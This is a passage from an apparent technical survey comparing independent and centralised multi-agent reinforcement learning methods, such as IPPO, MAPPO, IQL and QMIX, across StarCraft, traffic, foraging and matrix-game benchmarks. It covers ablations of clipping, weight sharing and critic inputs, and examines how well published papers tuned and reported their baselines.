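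The benchmark also includes the climbing and penalty games of Claus and Boutilier, repeated for 25 rounds. In the penalty game with $k$ at −25 or below, all nine algorithms settled on the safe middle action, with a return of about 50 out of a possible 250. In the climbing game most methods scored 175, or 7 per round. IQL had the highest average, 195, which is what it would score if one run in five found the best joint action and the other four earned 7 per round. Centralised training did not help against relative overgeneralisation in these games. The hyperparameter search also found nothing like the slow decline in exploration that had let Matignon and colleagues' tabular IQL nearly solve the penalty game.

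### Default settings on arcade games

*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* took a different approach to fairness by leaving every algorithm at its default settings. It ran each one five times on four games from the PettingZoo library. The independent learners were a deep Q-network (DQN), its recurrent version and PPO, all with weights shared between agents that were alike.

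Two of the games were cooperative. In Simple Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target, so they have to communicate. The recurrent Q-learner matched the centralised methods, but the independent learners without memory did not. In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, memoryless networks did better than recurrent ones. DQN beat QMIX and COMA, but both used recurrent networks, so this result is weak evidence about centralisation. MAPPO did better than the independent learners. The paper attributes this to a critic that receives the joint action, although MAPPO's critic, as Yu and colleagues define it, receives no actions.

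In Space Invaders, the independent learners also did about as well with a team reward, the sum of both players' scores, as when each player received only its own score. With two players who can't get in each other's way, a teammate's points apparently add only a tolerable amount of noise to the reward. That fits the small gaps in the simpler benchmarks, but it may not hold for a team of 27.

In Pong, the algorithms played one another from both sides of the screen. DRON, which models its opponent explicitly, performed best, with DQN close behind. No other algorithm, including MAPPO and MADDPG, won more than half its games. The independent agents did worse in the fourth game, in which three predators chase a faster prey. They learned to perform well individually but failed to cooperate with their allies or compete with their enemies.

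### Traffic signals

Independent learning has practical appeal in traffic control because a junction that learns from its own sensors needs no link to the next one. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon (2021) built RESCO, a test suite based on realistic road layouts. It compares independent deep Q-learning and IPPO with two learning methods from the traffic literature, MPLight and FMA2C, and an extended MPLight. It also includes three controllers that don't learn: a fixed schedule, a greedy rule and "max pressure".

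Ault and Sharon found that earlier learning algorithms were not robust to changes in what the sensors could detect or to the replacement of stylised junctions with realistic ones. A specialised controller may therefore owe its lead over other methods to the simplified junctions on which its designers tested it. RESCO also includes independent learners as candidates in their own right, alongside controllers a city might install.

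### How much coordination StarCraft requires

Independent learners are known to fail in games such as the climbing game, yet IPPO did well on SMAC's StarCraft maps, which researchers had regarded as tests of coordination. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested whether PPO avoids this failure using a stag hunt in which agents that attack alone incur a penalty of 2. IPPO suffered from relative overgeneralisation there, as many value decomposition methods do. They concluded that the SMAC maps probably don't contain this problem. One possible reason is that a battle unfolds over many steps, so agents can coordinate one after another, whereas agents in a matrix game must switch actions simultaneously.

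*SMACv2* (2022) reports a more basic weakness. It compares policies that received the usual observations and the current time step with policies that received only the time step and the agent's own label. The latter policies could not see enemies or teammates, so they could learn only which actions to take at each time step. They did significantly worse overall but performed well on a range of the original maps.

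A team following a fixed timetable of actions can win only if the battle goes much the same way every time. *SMACv2* argues that SMAC is a poor test of acting under partial observation because, without enough randomness, a team needs to learn good actions for only one course of events. It sets out to provide a new benchmark with more randomness.

This limits what we can conclude from IPPO's results on SMAC. If the time step nearly determines where the enemies are, a local critic can learn what they are probably doing, and a centralised critic adds little. Hanabi deals new cards every game, so players cannot work out the missing information from the time step, and MAPPO's centralised critic did help there. The same limit applies to QMIX and VDN, which gained much of their reputation on the same SMAC maps. Their leads over IQL there are equally weak evidence of coordination under uncertainty.

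### Comparisons from 2026

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, looked at how teams cooperate as well as how much they score. In their main testbed, STAT, agents choose among tasks scattered over a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents pick the same task, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a turn. Every agent observes the full state. The study ran each of its nine configurations, which had three to nine agents, five times.

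In seven of the nine configurations, IPPO and MAPPO had the same returns to two decimal places and the same confidence interval widths. They were almost certainly running the same computation, as in the football drills, so these ties are not evidence that independent learning handles missing information well.

IQL's returns were usually only a few per cent below the best method's, but its agents clashed over tasks far more often. With nine agents, an average of 0.62 IQL agents lost a turn each time the team had tasks to assign, compared with 0.36 for VDN, 0.24 for IPPO and 0.17 for MAA2C. IQL's return there was 6% below that of MAA2C, which had the highest. Cardei and colleagues then added a penalty for picking a task that another agent gets. The penalty reduced the rate of clashes by 12% for QMIX but by only 4% for IQL, and hardly changed the returns.

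The same study ran foraging games in EPyMARL. IQL did best with two agents, collecting nearly all the food. When the agents could see the whole grid, 19% of its attempts to pick up food failed, compared with 53% for MAPPO. With three agents, IQL's return fell to 0.30 under full observation and 0.63 under partial observation, while MAPPO scored 0.98 and 0.87 and IPPO 0.99 and 0.79. QMIX did worse than IQL in all four settings.

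In the warehouse, IPPO's average was higher than MAPPO's on two of the three tasks, for example 2.7 deliveries to 0.1 in the small warehouse with four robots. This should carry little weight, because MAPPO had reached 27.0 on that task in the EPyMARL benchmark, also after 40 million steps. The older figure is the best point in training and the newer one is a final score, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Cardei and colleagues started from EPyMARL's standard settings for both methods and did not tune them for each environment. Their IPPO also fell short of its earlier result, though by less. The same thing happened with StarCraft in 2020, when a centralised critic performed poorly until it was tuned.

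Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, compare independent and centralised training in 20 environments that simulate business relationships, where agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. They trained 16 algorithms with settings fixed across all environments, then compared the best centralised method with the best independent one in each of four groups of games. The same version of soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for staying random, was the best independent method in all four groups.

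The independent learner was 7.7% ahead in games about trust and 11.8% ahead in games about collective effort. Centralised training was 4.8% ahead in games where the agents depend directly on one another, and its 2.9% lead in games about reciprocity was within the margin of error. In a simulation of Apple's app store, independent learning led by 8.1% when each agent received only its own payoff, but centralised training led by 3.5% when all received the average. The averaged reward is the closest of these cases to a team reward, so these results support independent learners less in cooperative tasks than the overall tally suggests.

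The table lists the re-tests with the tuning that each involved.

| Study | Tasks | Tuning | Outcome for independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 16 SMAC maps | Some IPPO settings chosen by map; MAPPO scores from another paper | IPPO beat QMIX and MAPPO on three very hard maps |
| Yu and colleagues | Particle tasks, 23 SMAC maps, football, Hanabi | Equally large searches for the PPO methods, QMIX and MADDPG | IPPO close to MAPPO except on 27m_vs_30m and in Hanabi with more players |
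| *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* | 25 tasks in five groups | Grid search for each algorithm on one task per environment | IA2C and IPPO competitive on most tasks; IQL failed with sparse rewards, as did VDN and QMIX |
| *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* | Four PettingZoo games | None | Level with centralised methods in some fully observable games; poor at mixed cooperation and competition |
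| *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* | Realistic traffic junctions | Not a comparison of tuning | Independent Q-learning and IPPO included as full competitors; earlier learning methods not robust to new sensors and layouts |
| *SMACv2* | Original SMAC maps | Not a comparison of tuning | Policies that observed only the time and their own label did well on a range of maps, which weakens SMAC as evidence for any method |
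| Cardei and colleagues | Task allocation, foraging, warehouse | Small search for the Q-learning methods in task allocation; standard settings for the PPO methods | IPPO identical to MAPPO in most fully observable settings; IQL close on return but with more clashes |
| Pant and Yu | 20 mixed-motive games | Same settings in every game | Ahead in two groups of games, behind in one, unresolved in one |

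## Ablation experiments on what the strong results depend on

IPPO has the same basic design as IAC, which COMA outperformed in 2017, so some detail must explain why IPPO did so much better. Researchers test such details with ablations, removing one at a time and measuring how much performance drops. They have done this for IPPO's clipping and for the weight sharing used in both IPPO and MAPPO. They have also compared local critics with centralised ones to find out whether using a local critic hurts performance.

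### Removing the clipping

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed both the policy clip and the value clip from IPPO. The resulting variant of IAC with shared weights did poorly on all six SMAC maps they tried. Policy clipping was essential, and adding value clipping helped on some maps, including corridor and MMM2. In single-agent work, value clipping seems to help only when the critic's estimates are noisy.

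Clipping also makes the average update smaller, so IAC may have done worse because it was learning too fast. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues lowered IAC's learning rate, and it still performed much worse than IPPO. A lower rate shrinks every update in the same proportion, whereas clipping stops further updates only from samples whose action probability has already changed by 20%. The researchers suggest that clipping prevents the occasional disastrous update, which would also keep each agent's learning problem from shifting too abruptly.

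The published settings make such a large effect from clipping hard to explain. On corridor, 6h_vs_8z and MMM2, IPPO went through each batch once, in two halves, so it took only two gradient steps before collecting new data. At the first step the policy has not changed since it collected the data, so $\rho$ is 1 for every sample and the clip does nothing. The clip can act only at the second step, after one small change to the policy. If the ablations used these settings, something else may have contributed to the difference.

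*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* gives another reason for doubt. Its IA2C has no clipping but beat IPPO on 3s5z and in the foraging game with four agents, and about matched it on corridor. It fell far behind on 3s_vs_5z and in the warehouse with two robots. The two algorithms differ in more than clipping, so the comparison is less clean than an ablation, but it suggests that an independent actor-critic can sometimes do well without clipping.

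### Why the clipping range should depend on the size of the team

PPO's clip is a cheap substitute for a trust region, a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. The usual measure of that movement is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If an agent goes from attacking half the time to attacking 60% of the time, and otherwise retreats, the distance is 0.1. For a single agent, theory guarantees that the return after an update is at least

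$$L - \frac{4\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $L$ is the new policy's return as estimated from the old policy's data, $\xi$ is the size of the largest advantage, and $\alpha$ is the largest distance the policy has moved in any state. The penalty shrinks with the square of the step, so a small enough step in a direction that increases $L$ is certain to increase the actual return.

The proof assumes a stationary environment, so it does not cover IPPO, whose agents all update at once. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, derived a replacement. They split the change in agent $k$'s environment into $N$ parts, one for each agent's update, and obtained

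$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl[\,\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j \;-\; \frac{2N\gamma\xi}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha\Bigr]$$

where $\tilde\pi_k$ is the updated policy, $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s update, and $\alpha$ is now the sum of the average distances that all the agents' policies have moved. If every agent's ratio $\rho$ stays between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, each policy moves by at most $\epsilon$ and the team by at most $N\epsilon$. To keep the team's total below some limit $\delta$, each agent therefore needs a clipping range of $\delta/N$. With $\delta = 1$, that is 0.2 for five agents, 0.1 for ten and 0.04 for 27.

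The formula does not support Sun and colleagues' description of this result as a guarantee of steady improvement. No agent's estimated gain can exceed $2\xi$ times the distance its policy moved, so the total gain is at most $2\xi\alpha$. With ten agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 990 times this maximum gain. Both terms shrink in proportion to $\alpha$, so smaller steps don't help, and the right-hand side is never positive. The theorem limits how much harm one update can do, and that limit gets looser as the team grows. *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) also argues that IPPO may fail to improve because all the agents change at once. It adds that holding each agent to very small updates would make learning much slower.

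The $\delta/N$ rule can still be tested, and Sun and colleagues did so on SMAC. With the clip fixed at 0.1, the team's total distance grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, as predicted. The clip limited the ratios fairly loosely. On 2s3z, some ratios exceeded 1.2 with a clip of 0.1 after enough passes over the data, and some reached 1.6 with a clip of 0.3. Without any clip, the policies' average distances were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8.

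On the four maps where the paper compared returns, a clipping range of 0.1 beat larger values. With 0.5 or 1.0, learning soon levelled off, especially with 10 or 27 agents. A range of 0.01 made updates too small to improve the policy on maps with five and eight agents. For the largest teams, the paper recommends values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. IPPO's usual setting of 0.2 may have hurt its performance on 27m_vs_30m, the one SMAC map where it trailed MAPPO badly, although MAPPO clips in the same way.

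They also tried clipping the team's joint ratio, which is the product of the agents' individual ratios. Clipping each agent's ratio separately still lets this product grow with the size of the team. Clipping the product gave better results on both large maps, 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m, and the advantage was greater when the clipping was looser. Computing the product requires every agent's action probabilities, so centralised training did help here, through the policy update rather than the critic.

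Both clipping studies used only StarCraft. The nearest evidence from other tasks comes from *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, which replaces the fixed clip with two coefficients that each agent adjusts as it learns. This method beat IPPO in most of the paper's tests, which included continuous-action and fully observable tasks. How an independent learner limits its updates therefore seems to matter outside StarCraft too, but none of these studies tested the $\delta/N$ rule there.

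### What shared weights contribute

Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO on ten SMAC maps, once with shared weights and once with a separate actor and critic for each agent. On 2s3z and 1c3s5z the separate networks still won 99.1% of battles. The table gives median win percentages on five harder maps and the IPPO scores from the same paper.

| Map | MAPPO, shared weights | IPPO, shared weights | MAPPO, separate weights |
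|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 82.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 87.5 | 44.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 37.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 11.4 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 13.0 |

Replacing the centralised critic with a local one reduced performance by at most 4 points on these maps, while using separate weights instead of shared ones reduced it by 18 to 78 points. On 6h_vs_8z and MMM2, a team with shared weights and local critics beat a team with separate weights and centralised critics by more than 70 points.

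The weight-sharing ablation matters for whether IPPO counts as an independent learner. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that IPPO uses centralised training only by sharing weights. Yu and colleagues ran the ablation on MAPPO, but the two methods differ only in what the critic receives, so IPPO would probably lose about as much performance without shared weights. If shared weights count as centralised training, IPPO's wins on the hardest StarCraft maps depend heavily on centralised training.

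Some of the gap must come from the extra data that a shared network trains on, so separate networks might catch up given enough training. Pina and colleagues found that IQL agents solved 3s_vs_5z with or without shared weights, but much more slowly without them. In Tan's 1993 experiments with hunter agents, a shared table likewise sped up learning but did not improve the final result. We can't tell from Yu and colleagues' final scores whether their separate networks were learning slowly or had stopped improving.

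Agents that share weights can still fail to coordinate. Pina and colleagues also trained IQL on a pursuit game in which four predators hunt two prey and the team loses 3 points whenever a predator attacks alone. IQL did not learn the task with or without shared weights, and larger networks made no difference. Both versions earned positive rewards once the agents could send each other messages, but this requires a communication link during execution as well as training.

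The benefit of sharing weights extends beyond StarCraft. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* tested nine algorithms with and without sharing and found higher average returns with sharing in every group of tasks except the matrix games. The differences in the averages were too small to be clearly significant, but sharing helped a lot in some tasks, such as the speaker-and-listener task and the foraging and warehouse tasks with the sparsest rewards. Useful experience is scarcest in those tasks, which fits the explanation that sharing helps by giving each network more training data. Crites and Barto's elevator cars did equally well with separate networks, but they trained for 60,000 simulated hours.

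Agents can also share parameters with only some of the others, such as those of the same type. *FP3O* (Feng, Xing and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing theory for multi-agent PPO does not fit all such arrangements. It derives a version of the algorithm that does, and reports that this version beat strong baselines in StarCraft and on simulated robots.

Recent papers still disagree on how to label methods that share parameters. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses "IPPO" only for agents with separate weights. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists parameter sharing under CTDE, while *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* lists it under decentralised training.

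### Agents that share nothing

A smaller group of researchers studies agents that cannot share anything during training. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reviews these methods, both for teams with one shared reward and for teams that aim to maximise the sum of their individual rewards. It describes the area as not thoroughly studied, because agents with no information about each other are hard to analyse theoretically.

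Some methods improve on IQL and IPPO under the same restrictions. *Decentralized Policy Optimization* presents an actor-critic method, and Jiang and Lu proposed I2Q, a form of Q-learning, in 2022. According to *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024), I2Q provably reaches the best joint policy, but only in deterministic environments. Lauer and Riedmiller's work in 2000 had the same limit.

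*Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* also points out that these agents explore separately, by occasionally acting at random, so they rarely find a reward that takes several of them to earn. Its method makes the agents less isolated by having them tell one another how novel their experiences are. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) allows more communication. Its PPO agents train separately but can broadcast their policy weights, and each agent averages the weights it receives with its own. This raised the median performance and made results more consistent between runs. Tan's hunters had averaged their tables in much the same way. Agents can therefore get some of the benefit of shared weights without a central trainer, provided they can communicate while learning.

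### Why a centralised critic may add nothing

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that local and centralised critics give the actors the same gradient on average. Let $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ be a centralised critic that receives everyone's histories and actions, and $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ a local one. Once both have learned the true values of the current policies,

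$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\,\bigr]$$

The local value is the centralised value averaged over whatever the teammates might have observed and done. The actor needs that average because its policy can depend only on $h_i$. A local critic does the averaging as it learns, whereas with a centralised critic it happens over many samples in the actor's updates.

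Their example is a game about breakfast. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka:

| | Milk | Vodka |
|---|---|---|
| **Cereal** | 3 | 0 |
| **Pickles** | 0 | 1 |

If both agents choose at random, the local critic always values cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. The centralised critic values cereal at 3 when the partner picked milk and at 0 when it picked vodka, which also averages 1.5 but has a variance of 2.25. Both critics push the first agent towards cereal, but the centralised one does so less steadily. Lyu and colleagues prove that its updates can never have a lower variance than the local critic's.

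COMA's counterfactual term reduces this noise but does not remove it. For cereal, the term is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ when the partner picks milk and $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ when it picks vodka. These average 0.5, with a variance of 1.

The same proof explains why centralised critics don't solve the climbing game. Each actor still learns from the average over its partner's choices. In 50 runs of each method, agents with either kind of critic settled on the joint action with a reward of 5, while a controller that chose both actions found the one with a reward of 11 every time.

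The result assumes that the critics have converged, which never quite happens while the policies keep changing. It also assumes that the centralised critic receives histories, whereas most published methods give it the state. Finally, it compares critics that score actions, but IPPO and MAPPO use a critic that scores only the situation, and subtract its estimate from the rewards the team collected. In the breakfast game such a critic predicts 1, the average of the four payoffs, so the advantage of cereal is either 2 or −1, and its variance is also 2.25, even with a local critic. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether IPPO or MAPPO has noisier updates.

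On the first condition, Lyu and colleagues note that non-stationarity makes a local critic harder to train than a centralised one. In practice, the choice is between a local critic that may be inaccurate and a centralised one that makes the actor's updates noisier.

The comparison of centralised and local critics used grid-searched settings and 20 runs per method. On most tasks, including SMAC, pursuit games and box pushing, the two performed about equally well. Where they differed, the local critic was usually more reliable. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen for it at a small penalty before opening a door. The reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and immediately opened the same pre-agreed door, for an average reward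 of −15. Agents with local critics did better. Local critics also did better in several navigation tasks, and in a pursuit game their advantage grew as the grid was enlarged to 12 by 12.

This evidence comes mostly from outside StarCraft, so it is broader than the evidence on clipping. It also agrees with the results of Sun and colleagues, who found that IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on four SMAC maps with the clipping range set according to team size.

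### When the state helps and when it misleads

Published centralised critics usually receive the state of the game, not the agents' histories. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that a critic that receives only the state can push the actors in the wrong direction, even after it has converged. Such a critic gives the same value to every history that leads to the same state, although the agents may know much more after one history than after another.

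In Dec-Tiger, for example, the state is just the tiger's position, which stays the same while the agents listen. Suppose the agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are 99.9% sure of its position, and opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93 on average. The state-only critic values another round of listening at −18.175, whichever door hides the tiger and whatever the agents have heard, so the actors get no credit for having gathered information.

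Giving the critic both the state and the histories makes its gradient correct on average again. In theory, this critic produces the noisiest updates, because its values vary with information the actor lacks. For example, a waiter who doesn't know whether a customer wants tea or coffee gets an average reward of zero for serving tea, but a critic given the customer's preference scores each serving as either +1 or −1. But in practice, this critic is often easier to learn than one based on histories alone. In a predator-and-prey task, it did better than critics with only the state or only the histories, and Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the safe choice. Yu and colleagues had reached a similar design for MAPPO's critic by trial and error.

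State-only critics do well when agents gain little from remembering. When Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics, the state-only critic was the best overall in most of the SMAC scenarios they tried. Units in SMAC observe everything within a fixed range, and what lies beyond it rarely affects what they should do. A critic therefore loses little useful information by receiving the state instead of the history, and the state is a much shorter input. Researchers developed state-only centralised critics on benchmarks that suit them, which helps explain why these critics became standard.

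The bias of a state-only critic can even help by accident. In Move Box, two agents must push a box together to either a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. Agents with local critics or centralised history critics pushed it to the near target, while agents with a state-only critic pushed it to the far one. But the bias is an unpredictable error in the gradient, so it is not a reliable way to escape a poor equilibrium. In a recycling task that also required two agents to act together, none of the critics produced cooperation.

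### Sampling error when agents explore separately

Lyu and colleagues' theorem concerns the average gradient, but agents learn from finite batches. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, found that the resulting sampling error can steer independent policies away from the best joint action even when the average gradient points towards it.

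In their example, both agents earn 12 if both play A and 2 if both play B. If they differ, the one that plays A earns 0 and the other earns 6. Against a random partner, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so both agents should drift towards A and reach the best outcome. Now suppose that over four rounds the first agent plays A, B, A, B and the second plays B, A, B, A. Each has played both actions twice, as its policy prescribes, but A always earned 0 and B always earned 6, so both move towards B. Four rounds produce two mismatches of each kind about 2% of the time, and such evenly mismatched batches are much rarer when batches are large. In a bigger task, however, the agents may visit any particular state only a few times per batch.

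Correcting each agent's sampling separately doesn't solve the problem, because the agents can keep alternating between the two mismatches forever. Corrado and Hanna's method, CoSER, uses a central controller to collect the training data. The controller raises the probability of joint actions that have come up less often than the agents' current policies would produce them. The agents then learn from that data as usual and act separately after training.

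The CoSER experiments used MAPPO, classed there as independent because its critic doesn't receive the joint action, with 100 runs on each task. CoSER raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a boulder-pushing game and 10 in a foraging game. A version that corrected each agent's sampling separately gained little and lost 20 points in the grid world. On 18 of the 21 two-by-two matrix games, ordinary sampling already succeeded in at least 95% of runs, so sampling error matters mainly in games where the agents are already close to settling on a poor outcome.

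In several of the games, Corrado and Hanna rescaled the rewards so that the average gradient pointed to the best joint action from the start. This isolates sampling error, but it also removes the obstacle that usually makes independent learners fail in these games. The experiments used small games, not StarCraft. CoSER's controller has to handle every joint action, so the current version would be hard to apply to the larger SMAC maps.

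## How papers tuned, reported and described independent learners

Changing the clipping range, the weight sharing or the critic's input can shift a StarCraft score by dozens of percentage points, so readers can't judge a results table without knowing how the researchers set up each method. Published papers often leave out many of these details, and their scores for the same algorithm can differ widely.

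### A census of 75 papers

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) with neural networks, published from 2016 to early 2022. It recorded each paper's algorithms, test environments, number of training runs and measures of uncertainty. Together the papers used 150 algorithms, 73% of them only once. The table shows nine of the ten used most often.

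| Algorithm | Training | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Centralised | 35 |
| MADDPG | Centralised | 25 |
| VDN | Centralised | 23 |
| COMA | Centralised | 22 |
| IQL | Independent | 20 |
| MAPPO | Centralised | 10 |
| QPLEX, an extension of QMIX | Centralised | 10 |
| QTRAN | Centralised | 8 |
| IAC | Independent | 8 |

IQL appeared in about a quarter of the papers and IAC in about a tenth. COMA appeared in 22 papers, so at least 14 ran COMA without IAC, its closest independent counterpart. Readers of those papers therefore had little basis for judging how much COMA's centralised critic contributed.

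The most common test suites were SMAC, used in 37 papers, and the particle tasks from the MADDPG paper, used in 33. Thirteen papers tested only on SMAC. Only nine used matrix games, where earlier researchers had most carefully documented the failures of independent learners.

Of the 75 papers, 26 gave no measure of spread, 22 did not state the number of training runs, and 49 did not state how many test episodes each score was based on. Only one used a statistical test. SMAC papers usually trained each method about five times, whereas work on the older StarCraft battles had used 10 to 20 runs. With five runs and no measure of spread, a reader can't tell whether a gap of a few points is real or due to chance.

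Gorsane and colleagues urge researchers to describe their tuning and give every baseline the same computing budget for it. But their checklist of practices has no entry for tuning, so we cannot tell from the census how often independent learners were tuned less than the methods they were compared with.

### The same algorithm with different scores

Gorsane and colleagues compared the win rates that different papers had published for QMIX and found large disagreements on several SMAC maps. On MMM2, differences in game version and training length explained some of the spread. But scores still differed among papers that matched on these and every other detail they reported. Gorsane and colleagues attributed the remaining spread to unreported differences in code or testing. Two papers also published different scores for IAC on the older 5m battle, so independent learners probably had the same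 problem.

The choice of maps can change how algorithms rank, even when the runs are the same. SMAC has no required set of maps, and most papers use only a few. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the runs that Samvelyan and colleagues had released for IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps. QMIX performed best across all 14 maps, but on a subset of six, VDN did as well as QMIX and learned faster.

The choice of maps matters even more for IQL. In the published medians, QMIX leads IQL by an average of 34 points over the 14 maps, but by less than 10 on that subset of six. Depending on which six maps are chosen, the lead could range from 2 to 66 points.

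A map's difficulty rating can also depend on which methods people have tried. Gorsane and colleagues found that several supposedly hard maps, most clearly corridor, were easy for independent algorithms, so a baseline that researchers had dismissed was useful for checking the benchmark.

### Independent baselines in later papers

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the census to 29 papers from April to December 2022. None of them used COMA, IAC or central-V. MADDPG's share fell from 35.2% to 25.8%, and MAPPO appeared in 16.1%. The paper describes independent learners as declining in one passage and as absent in another, so the exact number is unclear, but both indicate a decline.

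Singh and colleagues attribute the disappearance of COMA and the decline of MADDPG as baselines to poor performance on current benchmarks. That reason fits independent learners less well, because IPPO had already done well on SMAC. Singh and colleagues also consider the loss of independent baselines a problem for the field, since these baselines help researchers see the trade-offs of a newer method. A paper that compares its method only with QMIX can't show that the task needed centralised training.

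Reporting did not improve much either. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. The figures for spread went from 33.8% to 31%. It is unclear what these figures count, but they are probably the share of papers that gave no measure of spread, since 26 of the 75 papers in the first census gave none. QMIX scores still varied between papers, and the variation had shrunk considerably only on easy maps.

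A later review, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, also reports inconsistent baselines and test procedures in offline learning, where agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data and never act during training. Its simple, carefully implemented baselines matched or beat the best claimed result on 35 of 47 datasets from earlier work. This evidence of weak baselines comes from a neighbouring field, so it bears on independent learners only by analogy.

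Some papers still include independent baselines. In 2026, Cardei and colleagues ran both IQL and IPPO alongside VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAPPO, and marked which changes between team sizes were statistically significant.

### How tuning changed the rankings of centralised methods

Poor tuning also held back the centralised methods. By 2021 several groups had reported beating QMIX with variants of it, most of which relaxed its rule that the team value never falls when one agent's value rises. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, read the code and found that the variants also differed from QMIX in many settings unrelated to the rule. One variant, LICA, had a critic with about 29.7 million weights, compared with 41,000 in QMIX's mixing network. The published rankings also conflicted,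 with the new methods QPLEX and DOP beating QMIX in the papers that introduced them and losing to it in another group's paper.

Hu and colleagues then changed QMIX's settings one at a time:

- With eight copies of the game running in parallel, replacing the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) with a common alternative called Adam raised the win rate on corridor by 100 points.
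- Letting exploration decline over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Stretching the decline to a million steps made learning collapse.
- Widening the network's layers from 64 units to 256 added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
- A replay memory of 5,000 episodes gave steadier learning than one of 20,000. Hu and colleagues' explanation is partly that stored experience goes out of date faster when several agents are learning.

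They also tuned all these settings for QMIX on each map separately. For a fairer comparison, they ran the same grid search for every method on two maps and used the resulting settings everywhere. The table shows median win percentages, with VDN's scores taken from the original SMAC paper.

| Map | QMIX, before tuning | QMIX, tuned for each map | VDN, 2019 | VDN, after the grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
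| corridor | 0 | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 | 0 | 87 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 | 2 | 43 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 1 | 96 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

Tuning does not account for all of VDN's improvement, because Hu and colleagues also trained for 10 million steps, about five times the usual length in early SMAC papers, and used a newer version of the game. Still, VDN's score on corridor differs by 98 points between the two papers, more than the gap between IQL and VDN on any map in 2019.

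After every method had the same search over settings, QMIX beat all its variants. Averaged over nine hard StarCraft maps and a pursuit game, it scored 94.9%, while the variants that also use Q-learning scored 90.5% to 92.7%. VDN, which adds up the agents' values, scored 91.2%. Some of the policy-based variants did far worse, with LICA at 29.2%. The published ranking of the methods had therefore depended largely on settings, and most of the complexity added after VDN raised scores by a few points at best on these tasks.

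Hu and colleagues did not run IQL. Outdated experience harms IQL at least as much as QMIX, so a suitable memory size and slower exploration would probably help it too, but that is a guess. The closest test is in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, which tuned IQL with the same grid search as its rivals. Equal tuning narrowed IQL's deficit, but IQL still trailed QMIX on some StarCraft maps and beat it on another.

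### From "most popular" to "merely a baseline"

Independent learning once had a better reputation. In their 2017 paper on replay, Foerster and colleagues called IQL "the simplest and most popular approach to multi-agent RL". They wrote that conventional wisdom held non-stationarity to be "not severe in practice". They cited Matignon and colleagues for IQL's successes, although IQL had mostly failed the climbing game in that study. They cautioned that none of this evidence came from deep learning. That was fair for the studies they cited, but Tampuu and colleagues had already trained independent deep Q-networks on Pong.

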